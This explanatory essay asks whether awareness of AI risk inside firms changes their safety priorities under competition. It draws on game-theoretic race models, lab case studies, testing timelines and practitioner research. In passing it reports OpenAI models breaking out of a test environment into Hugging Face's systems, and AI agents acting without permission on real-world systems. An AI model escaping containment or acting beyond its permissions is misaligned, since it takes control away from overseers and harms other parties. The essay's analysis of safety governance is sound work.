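# Does awareness of AI risk inside companies change their safety priorities under commercial competition?

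## What would show that awareness of AI risk has changed a firm's priorities?

Companies that build AI employ many people who think the technology could do serious harm, from biased or unreliable products to the loss of human control over very capable systems. These companies also compete for customers, investors and skilled staff, and a company that slows down to be careful may lose some of them to a rival. The question is whether awareness of the danger changes what these firms do or only what their people say. It covers two different groups: the many ordinary firms that build or use AI products, and the few *frontier labs*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general models.

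Anthropic in September 2026 is a good first case. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported these statements alongside details of the company's business. Anthropic was reportedly working on more powerful models, and in June it had filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Yet it had also taken steps to pause training while it investigated AI agents that had acted without permission on real-world systems.

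Someone who considers only the share sale will conclude that the worry doesn't affect what the company does, and someone who considers only the pause will conclude that it does. Ideally, we would know how Anthropic would have behaved with less worried staff, but nobody can observe that.

### Belief, priority and cost

It helps to separate what people in a firm believe from what the firm does. *Salience* means how present a risk is in the minds of people in a firm. A lab where everybody talks about extinction over lunch has high salience, whether or not it acts on the concern. *Safety priority* is the weight a firm gives to preventing harm when that means giving up money, time, staff, computing power or market position. The definition requires a sacrifice because much safety work is also good for business. A chatbot that insults customers or leaks their data will drive them away, so even a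 firm indifferent to harm would fix it. Evidence of priority therefore has to come from *costly action*, meaning a step that a firm would not take for commercial reasons alone, such as delaying a product, withholding it, or moving staff off capability work (the work of making models more powerful).

Researchers who study how states convince one another use a similar idea. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes costly signals as statements or actions that the sender would lose money, reputation or political standing by backing down from. It says a government or firm can send such signals about AI by making a public commitment, spending money upfront on something like a test facility, or accepting a cost that falls due later. A lab that publishes a promise has made such a commitment, though perhaps a loose one, but it gives up nothing until the promise conflicts with something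 it wants.

### From a worry to a changed plan

Concern about AI risk changes a firm's plans only if someone notices a risk and raises it, a person with authority hears it, the firm changes its resources or dates in response, and the change lasts.

Firms that employ specialists to notice problems can still fail to notice them. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

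People who notice a risk may say nothing because each assumes it is somebody else's responsibility. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in similar jobs about generative AI, and found that this diffused responsibility kept them from acting. Money can also keep people quiet. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he had not known about the provision and that the company had never enforced it.

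Product managers handle a software team's daily decisions, and engineers and ethicists tend to treat them as the people to convince. But the managers Smith and colleagues studied saw themselves as having the more modest role of upholding standards that leaders above them had set. So an engineer can raise a concern with a product manager and still not reach anyone who feels entitled to stop a launch.

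OpenAI knew of the risk that its Superalignment team was set up to address, but reportedly did not give the team the resources it had promised. The company announced the team in July 2023, to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is processing power, mostly specialised chips.) A co-founder of the company, Ilya Sutskever, led the team, and OpenAI's announcement admitted that it had no solution for steering a superintelligence. Yet about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything near that share and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent, which could have meant 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and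 the bulk in the fourth. The sources disagreed over whether the shortage worsened after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 or had been a problem from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when both its leaders had resigned. The news site Axios reported that the company also dismantled its mission alignment team in early 2026. Closing a team does not prove that the work has ended, because its members may continue it elsewhere; OpenAI moved the remaining 25 or so members of Superalignment to other parts of the company. The work a firm assigns its people and chips to is therefore better evidence of its priorities than the names of its teams.

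### Attention and decoupling

A firm full of people who are sincerely worried about AI risk can still fail to act on it, and management research provides one possible explanation. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, argued that what a firm does follows from how it channels and distributes its decision-makers' attention. People can attend to only a few issues at once, and they act on those. Which issues they attend to depends more on the situation they are in than on what sort of people they are. The firm arranges those situations through its rules, resources and relationships, which affect who sits in which meeting, how long it runs, what is on the agenda and whose report reaches whom.

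Ocasio based the claim about situations on field experiments about littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and least when a clean place contained a single piece of litter. Their opinion of littering presumably stayed the same, but the one visible breach apparently reminded them of the rule.

A researcher who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI could spend a morning in a launch review without having to consider that risk, because the agenda covers only benchmark scores, prices and a rival's release date. Competition comes up routinely because firms have settled rules about which competitors to watch and what they are competing on. These rules are an important part of Ocasio's account, and they explain why hiring more worried people might change less than giving one of them a standing place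 on the agenda.

The attention-based view defines strategy as the pattern of organisational attention, as Joseph et al. (2024) note in *Research Frontiers on the Attention-Based View of the Firm*. If researchers then infer what a firm attends to from what it does, attention will explain every outcome but predict none. Testing the theory requires a separate measure of attention, such as agendas or reporting lines, taken before the decision.

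Another possible explanation is that leaders understand the danger but race anyway, because they expect someone less careful to win if they stop. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, criticized both companies in a post that Nolan quoted. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". This is one man's view, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hardly fits it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) opens with Pachocki's remark, written the same week, that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Nine days before he wrote that, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. The two explanations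 call for different remedies, because better agendas could help a firm that is not paying attention to the danger but would do little for one that understands it and has decided to race.

Sociologists use the term *decoupling* for a lasting difference between a firm's stated policy and its daily practice. In AI, the policy usually comes under *responsible AI*, most companies' name for work on fairness, privacy, safety and accountability. Leaders can cause decoupling by publishing principles for the sake of reputation, which critics call ethics washing. It can also arise when staff have unclear duties and no reward for carrying out the policy. Smith and colleagues point to outside pressure and commitment from senior management as conditions that tend to close the gap. They also distinguish steps product managers can take alone, such as reviewing their own team's work, from those that need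 the organisation's support, such as an audit or a delayed launch. Evidence that managers are taking the first kind of step is welcome, but it does little to show what the firm would give up for safety.

### Signs of priority, and how easily a firm could fake them

Outsiders cannot sit in on a firm's meetings, so they have to infer its priorities from outward signs. Commitments are the most obvious sign, but *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) gives a reason to be wary of them: everybody wants the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of following through. The paper suggests also looking at the signals organisations give off in their ordinary business. The table below lists six signs, starting with the easiest to fake. The order is a judgement, and a well-documented case of an easily faked sign can be stronger evidence than an unclear case of one that is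 hard to fake.

| Sign | How a firm could show it without caring more | What would make it convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Formal power to stop a release | Write a veto into policy and never use it | A case where someone used it against commercial wishes |
| Number of safety staff | Relabel existing jobs, or hire people and ignore them | Named staff moved off capability work |
| Computing power for safety | Promise a share without saying of what, or when | Allocation records open to an auditor |
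| Testing time | Give testers an early version, or no influence on the outcome | Dated access to the final version, and a reply to the findings |
| Delay | Call an engineering problem a safety delay | Evidence that the product was otherwise ready |
| Withheld product | Hold back something too costly or unfinished to sell | A finished product with buyers waiting |

Formal powers and job titles can exist entirely on paper. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored firms partly on a promise to empower their trust and safety teams. The criterion required a company to empower an "explicitly mentioned" team, so a firm could meet much of it by giving a team a name.

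The computing power a firm devotes to safety is a better sign of its priorities than headcount, because chips running safety experiments can't train the next product at the same time. But the Superalignment pledge shows that a promised share of computing power is weak evidence if the firm doesn't define it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had already argued that developers' claims are often too vague to assess from public information, and that this could feed a race to the bottom, in which each competitor becomes less cautious because the others do.

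Time spent on safety testing is one possible measure, but the disclosed figures do not establish a trend. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the periods that labs and outside testers have disclosed, with an AI model having done much of the search. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for seven days in early 2025, and its work on GPT-5 that summer took three weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Under the European Union's code of practice, by comparison, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. Many models have no disclosed testing period, and time with outside testers is different from the time a lab spends on its own testing.

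Access also depends on the firm's consent. Anthropic declined to let the same British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Testers who are given access may still have no influence. The institute could not verify that the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that a company has no obligation to listen to its testers anyway.

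Delaying or withholding a product can be strong evidence that a firm's priorities have changed, because the firm gives up revenue it can see. But launches are delayed for many reasons, and citing safety makes a firm look best. Establishing the real reason would require internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors should see how labs allocate computing power, read governance records and interview staff. Only at the highest of its four levels of assurance could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and the paper judges the top two levels not yet feasible.

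Numbers need the same suspicion. Widely circulated percentages for labs' safety budgets often cite no document or named person, and those that don't are best left out. The claim that OpenAI cut safety testing to a matter of days comes from a single *Financial Times* report citing eight unnamed people, which *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) passed on. The claim may well be right, but repetition by other outlets isn't further evidence for it.

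A traceable percentage can also mislead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimated the safety share of each lab's research from its publications. A reader then pointed out that the count seemed to miss safety posts that Anthropic publishes only on a separate site. Even a complete count would measure what labs choose to publish, which could differ greatly from what they spend money on.

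### Why cause is hard to prove

Even a costly action by a firm may have nothing to do with its awareness of AI risk. In the summer of 2026 the US government had Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks under export controls, and forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Over the same weeks OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking Washington to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Nolan's account makes clear that officials held back OpenAI's model, but someone who saw only the signatures and the delay might credit worried staff. The statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time, so it is good evidence that AI risk was on employees' minds but weak evidence that firms had made it a priority.

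The effect of awareness is normally hard to isolate, because a more capable model is more dangerous and also attracts more public alarm, more regulators and more customers. If a lab then tests for longer, its managers may care more about safety than they used to, or there may simply be more to test.

People also sort themselves between employers. Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, which gives worried people a reason to apply there. A firm could then have both worried staff and cautious policies without the staff having caused the policies. OpenAI lost at least six safety researchers within a few months, by Kahn's count, besides the two leaders of Superalignment. After departures like these, a survey of the remaining staff might find less worry even if nobody had changed their mind. If the firm then became less careful, it would be hard to tell whether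 the departures had caused the change or were an early sign of it.

Experiments would help, but they are rare. Only two of the 161 studies of practitioners reviewed in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) were controlled experiments, and no lab is likely to let researchers pick managers at random and make them worried about AI risk. Researchers can instead try to establish who raised a risk and when, whether the firm gave up anything through the decision that followed, and whether a regulator, a customer or a technical fault would have led to the same decision. They can also compare the firm with a rival that faced the same market and rules but had no such warning from its staff, though there are few frontier labs to choose from.

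Public evidence will also miss some real restraint. If a worried manager drops a product at the planning stage, the public sees no delayed or cancelled launch. A firm can easily claim many such cases, and outsiders cannot tell which claims are true without the firm's records.

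## Why would a firm that knows the danger still race?

Economists who model AI races usually assume that every firm knows how dangerous the technology is. The firms in their models often race anyway, because moving faster greatly improves a firm's chance of winning, while slowing down does little to prevent a disaster that a rival might cause. Most of this work concerns frontier labs competing to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some of it also applies to ordinary firms deciding when to release a product.

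### Two firms and one prize

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be fast or careful without knowing the other's choice. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast firm wins 80 per cent of the time. The winner then releases its system, which has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster if the winner was fast and a 5 per cent chance if it was careful. Each firm loses L in a disaster, whichever of them caused it. For simplicity, the winner keeps the prize even if there is a disaster.

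A firm's expected payoff is 100 times its chance of winning, minus L times the chance of a disaster. If one firm is fast and the other careful, the fast firm wins and causes a disaster with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the careful firm does so with probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the total chance of a disaster is 0.17. The table gives the payoffs in general and for three values of L.

| Firm's choice | Rival's choice | Firm's expected payoff | L = 100 | L = 500 | L = 1,200 |
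|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50 − 0.05L | 45 | 25 | −10 |
| Fast | Careful | 80 − 0.17L | 63 | −5 | −124 |
| Careful | Fast | 20 − 0.17L | 3 | −65 | −184 |
| Fast | Fast | 50 − 0.20L | 30 | −50 | −190 |

If the rival is careful, going fast adds 30 to a firm's expected prize and 12 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. Care is therefore the better choice when 0.12L is more than 30, so when L is above 250. If the rival is fast, being careful still lowers the firm's expected prize by 30 but lowers the chance of a disaster by only 3 points, from 0.20 to 0.17. Care is then the better choice only when L is above 1,000, or ten times the prize.

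When L is below 250, both firms race whatever they expect of each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At L = 100, for example, each firm gets 30 but would get 45 if both took care. Between 250 and 1,000, each firm does best by matching its rival, so the outcome is stable if both race or if both take care. Above 1,000, each firm takes care whatever its rival does.

Awareness of the danger raises L, because a firm that comes to think disasters twice as likely, or twice as bad, will act as if L had doubled. Suppose L goes from 200 to 400 at both firms. Each would then take care if it could count on the other to do the same, so they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. But they still have a problem of trust, because each will race if it expects the other to.

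In the middle range, a firm does better by taking care only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also take care is above (1,000 − L)/3L. That threshold is 78 per cent when L is 300, 50 per cent when it is 400 and 14 per cent when it is 700. A more fearful firm therefore needs less confidence in its rival, but its own fear doesn't give it that confidence. The rival has to be afraid as well, and the firm has to know it. If the rival's L is still 200, the rival will race, and a firm with an L of 400 will do best to race too.

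In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, similarly described responsible development as a *collective action problem*, in which companies would all be better off taking care but each expects to gain by cutting corners. They thought companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, gain a lot when everyone takes care, lose little when a rival cuts corners, gain little by cutting corners themselves, and expect to suffer badly if everyone does. Fear of a disaster mostly affects the last of these conditions. The three also thought that one-off games like the illustration are too pessimistic, since real companies deal with each other repeatedly and can build trust early or retaliate later.

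*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same three regions in a model where two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At low risk, the only equilibrium is a race. At medium risk, the firms may either race or *pace*, which means slowing down until safety research catches up. At high risk, racing is no longer stable. The firms in the model care only about profit, so a large enough danger can restrain even a selfish company. Faster safety research also favours pacing, but a race can remain stable even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about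 countries. Cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of racing exceed the advantage of being first, but racing can persist.

At L = 500 in the table, two racing firms each expect to lose 50. Dropping out would be worse. A firm that left while its rival kept going fast would still face a 20 per cent chance of losing 500, with no chance of the prize, so it would expect to lose 100. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) derives this result for an industry in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Reaching AGI has positive expected value for the firms only when there are fewer of them than a critical number, but above that number they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would affect these firms whether or not they took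 part, so they "may as well participate". A chief executive can therefore sincerely warn about extinction and keep spending billions on the race without being inconsistent.

### How much of the harm a firm bears

L is the firm's own loss, which may be a small part of the total harm. Suppose a disaster would do 10,000 in harm to the world. If the firm bears 10 per cent of that, L is 1,000, and if it bears 2.5 per cent, L is 250. A firm that bears 1 per cent has an L of 100 and will race, even if everyone who works there understands that the full harm is 10,000. Knowing what other people would suffer changes the decision only if the firm's leaders care about that suffering apart from the firm's own loss.

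The race in this example leaves society much worse off. When both firms go from careful to fast, the expected harm rises by 0.15 × 10,000, or 1,500. The firms as a group gain nothing, because one of them would have won the 100 anyway.

Companies normally pay for some of the damage they do, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Askell and colleagues think this is why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, have not abandoned safety. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a system is, and many of the people it harms never bought it. For example, a court buys a tool for assessing defendants before trial, but the defendants are harmed if it is biased. A company also cannot pay out more than it has, so others bear any damage beyond that amount, and the company has reason to give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

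Extinction is unusual among AI risks because it would also kill the executives, the shareholders and their children. Someone who takes that seriously might put L far above 1,000, while a manager whose hiring tool discriminates has no selfish reason to set it that high. Awareness could therefore affect decisions more at a frontier lab than at a company that uses AI to sort job applications, although the prize at the lab is also much larger.

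Firms overlook benefits to other people as well as harms. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) showed that a monopolist releases an AI product at the best time for society if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. A monopolist that keeps a third of the benefit as profit and pays for a third of the harm will time the release correctly, but if it pays for only a tenth of the harm, it will release too early. When the firm has rivals, equal shares are no longer enough to ensure the right timing.

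Making firms bear more of the harm may therefore help less than one would hope. In the illustration, if each firm had to count both firms' losses, the thresholds would halve, to 125 and 500, but there would still be a race below them. If the two firms agreed to split the prize equally whoever won, speed would gain them nothing, and any L above zero would make both careful.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much of the risk from racing arises because labs compete for a prize, and how much because they don't count all the harm they cause. In the model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, over a period that begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with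 a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 per cent chance. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than nine-tenths of that gap in risk if it is done first, and less if the labs are first made to count all the harm they cause. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent, which falls to 44 per cent if the racing labs' chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 75.

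Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest at whatever level would make labs race that fast, so the contest's large role in the results partly follows from this choice. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest produces the assumed race. In the model, requiring every racing lab to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, up from 5 per cent, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. If that is even roughly right, a lab could greatly increase the computing power it devotes to safety and still leave most of the danger in place by keeping up its speed.

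A firm that slows down alone also achieves much less than a common rule would. In the illustration, one careful firm lowers the chance of a disaster from 20 per cent to 17, while both together lower it to 5. Gan similarly found that when one lab adopts the cooperative pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris, they expect competitors to slow down in response if a company can convincingly commit to moving carefully. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing, because a rival cannot easily check a promise about future speed. Either result gives a lab a selfish reason to support rules that bind everyone, as some labs did in 2026 when they proposed shared limits.

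### Number, hostility and knowledge of rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later work often builds on. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity* towards its rivals. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

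In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), and if μ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

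With μ at 1.5 and enmity at its maximum, this formula gives a 25 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 70 per cent for five. Halving the enmity lowers those figures to zero and 40 per cent. A small μ raises the risk, because the teams then differ little in ability and a bit of carelessness can decide who wins.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with the same μ and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 25 per cent to 50 per cent when each team knows its own capability, and to about 52 per cent when each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. Every team in the model already knows exactly how likely its choices are to cause a disaster, so these results don't show that keeping people unaware of AI risk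 would make the race safer.

Fear of catastrophe also matters in this model, through the value of e. The model values a team's own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, so a team that thinks extinction is hundreds of times worse than losing to a rival has an e close to zero. Five teams with μ at 1.5 and no knowledge of anyone's capability would all choose complete safety once e fell to 0.3. Sincere fear can therefore end the race if every team shares it and carelessness doesn't add too much speed.

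In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), the least worried competitor has much more influence. Each player decides how loosely to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make a player stronger in the contest, but the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restraints that anyone chooses. A player that is more cautious than the loosest gives up ground and makes nobody safer, so they all end up equally reckless. Whether a given level of restraint can last depends on the player with the strongest desire to win, so raising awareness at every other firm would change nothing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which is about states, catastrophe hits all the racers alike and so cancels out of each one's decision. In the illustration, caution still has a small effect, because a firm facing a fast rival could lower the risk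 by 3 points.

Models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that they usually do, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters more than risk-taking. Polborn found that a race is most dangerous with two competitors, because in a larger field a small increase in recklessness is less likely to decide who wins. But *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which Polborn later wrote with two other economists, found that a more fragmented industry puts more resources into speed and runs a higher risk. In his earlier model, restraint carries no direct penalty and one reckless player endangers everybody, while in the later one safety and speed compete for the same limited resources. The later assumption seems closer to the situation of a lab that has to divide its chips between the two. Still, theory alone doesn't justify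 confidence that a merger between two labs would make the race safer.

The two models also differ on openness between rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build up a hidden lead before its rival can react. Armstrong and his colleagues found nearly the reverse. Timing probably explains much of the difference. In Armstrong's model, teams choose once, so they can use knowledge of a rival only to judge how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting, and each can hold back as long as it sees the other doing so. Real labs release AI models every few months and watch each other closely, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions better, at least until one lab believes that a single breakthrough will settle the race.

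### Releasing too early, or waiting too long

Competition also affects when firms release their products, and it can cause too much delay as well as too much haste. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two firms can each release an AI product now or test it privately and release it later. The first to release gets a larger market share. A release also reveals whether the product is safe, and because AI systems often share underlying technology, the rival learns something about the safety of its own product.

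If private testing is reliable, both firms would be better off waiting, since they would learn nothing from an early release that they could not learn from the tests. Each may release early anyway for fear of losing the market. Sometimes there are two stable outcomes, one in which both firms wait and one in which both rush, and a firm rushes only because it expects the other to. The economists call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out, and the same problem arises in the middle range of the illustration.

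If private testing is poor and the products are very similar, firms are tempted to wait instead of race. Both would gain from an early release, but each prefers to let the other go first and learn from what happens. One or both then wait longer than is best for the two firms together. An outsider might mistake this delay for conscientiousness.

As the product becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from rushing to waiting too long, and finally to neither releasing early, which is also what they would have agreed on together. In this model, awareness of danger can therefore stop premature release without any agreement between the firms. But the result assumes that a firm can withdraw a bad product and prevent further harm. That assumption is fair for a faulty chatbot, and perhaps for a self-driving car, but it would be badly wrong for a system that has escaped its developer's control.

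### How people behave in simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game that simulates a simplified race to develop very powerful AI. Teams of players represent the United States, China and large technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research effort, and they can keep some of these choices secret.

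The company teams spent much time persuading governments that AI safety was important, but often neglected it in their own research. Some put off safety work until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, teams often defected. Facilitators almost always offered the team about to deploy its most powerful AI an explicit chance to delay, but no team ever did so because of an imminent safety concern.

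Many of these players knew a lot about the risks. At least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge, and in at least ten, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. Five of the 43 games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many people in that movement work on AI risk. If awareness were enough to make people hold back, some of these players should have done so.

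This was still a game, however, and the players faced no real consequences if their AI turned out to be unsafe. The rules set the conditions for victory, and a dice roll usually decided whether the final AI was safe. Play stopped soon after deployment, so a reckless team had no reputation to protect. The three facilitators had helped design the game, judged the players' moves and later wrote the paper. They relied heavily on memory and had filled in record forms for only 17 of the sessions. There was no comparison group of players who knew nothing about AI risk, and such players might have behaved even worse. The refusals to delay are striking, but they are better evidence of how a winner-takes-all contest feels to its players than of what a board of directors would do.

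*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is closer to a controlled test. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The more often a player chose unsafe development, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending each round, so players could not know when it would end.

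Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either. But people were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though this result was weaker and depended on what else the researchers included in the analysis.

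The link to the rival's last move fits the idea that people treat the race as a matter of trust and copy what they see. But the researchers looked for it only after their original predictions had failed, so it needs another test. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether competition causes recklessness, because every participant faced a competitor. And the setback hit only the player who had taken the risks, whereas in the economic models a careful firm also suffers from its rival's disaster, which is the main reason it gains so little from care.

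Experts on AI take the race seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 of them in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. The experts rated competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities as the most severe, both at 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. They put the chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, at 16.6 per cent if organisations and governments carried on as usual. With practical countermeasures, their estimate fell to 10 per cent or less, while five other risks stayed above that level. These are opinions, probably shaped in part by the same models, but they suggest that the experts think the race can be made less dangerous.

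### What the models leave out

Most of the models treat a firm as a single decision-maker with one value of L. In a real company, the L that matters is that of whoever sets the launch date. A thousand researchers may each think disaster is a hundred times worse than losing, but the company will still race if the board disagrees. Worried staff can make a difference by resigning, because the prospect of losing them gives the board a reason to slow down even if its opinion of the danger hasn't changed. Models with a single decision-maker can't represent this effect.

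The results also depend heavily on how much advantage speed gives. If a fast firm in the illustration beat a careful one 60 per cent of the time instead of 80, the thresholds would drop from 250 and 1,000 to about 111 and 167. A modest amount of fear would then end the race, and the range in which trust matters would almost disappear. Askell and her co-authors acknowledged that being first may bring less advantage in AI than people suppose, since a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues similarly that supporters of a race between states may overestimate the gains, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Where safety work is also good for business, a careful firm gives up less than the models assume.

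Firms also disagree about how likely a disaster is, and each has a motive to overrate its own safety. A lab may think its system is less likely than a rival's to cause a disaster, and conclude that racing is responsible because a careful lab must lead. Two labs can both believe this, in which case greater fear of disaster would make both go faster. The illustration cannot produce that result because its firms agree about the danger and are equally dangerous when they make the same choice.

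## What happens when staff on product teams raise a risk?

Engineers and ethics specialists who notice that an AI product could do harm usually don't set its launch date. Most research on what happens next covers ordinary firms and product teams at big technology companies. It mostly concerns products that are unfair, unreliable or intrusive, and very little of it deals with frontier labs or catastrophic risks.

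More than half of the 421 software developers in a 2024 survey had regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Some of them may not have objected at the time.

### Awareness has grown, but support lags behind

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI work published between 2019 and August 2025. In the studies from before 2023, many developers had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs, and a few believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, even people with no formal responsible AI duties could explain why it mattered. This comparison is shaky because the interviewees differed from study to study. But Vaast, whose work the review covers, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also saw a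 broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

The work has also become more professional. Developers in the early studies tended to find bias by accident or look for it only after a public complaint. Since 2023, more developers have described regular procedures for testing fairness, and companies have created specialist jobs and review committees. Some staff now have performance targets for documenting how well a model works.

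More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. A similar number found that even the people assigned to the work often lack the expertise for it. Balayn and colleagues, for example, reported that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what they meant, then tried to justify their model with the ones they picked. Specialists often have to work within the product team's budget and timetable, and leaders frequently push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups find it harder than large companies to find time and money for responsible AI work.

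Complaints about low priority appear in studies from both 2019 and 2025, although awareness rose in between. This is some evidence that awareness alone doesn't change a firm's priorities. The evidence is limited because we can't tell from the number of papers mentioning a problem whether it has become milder.

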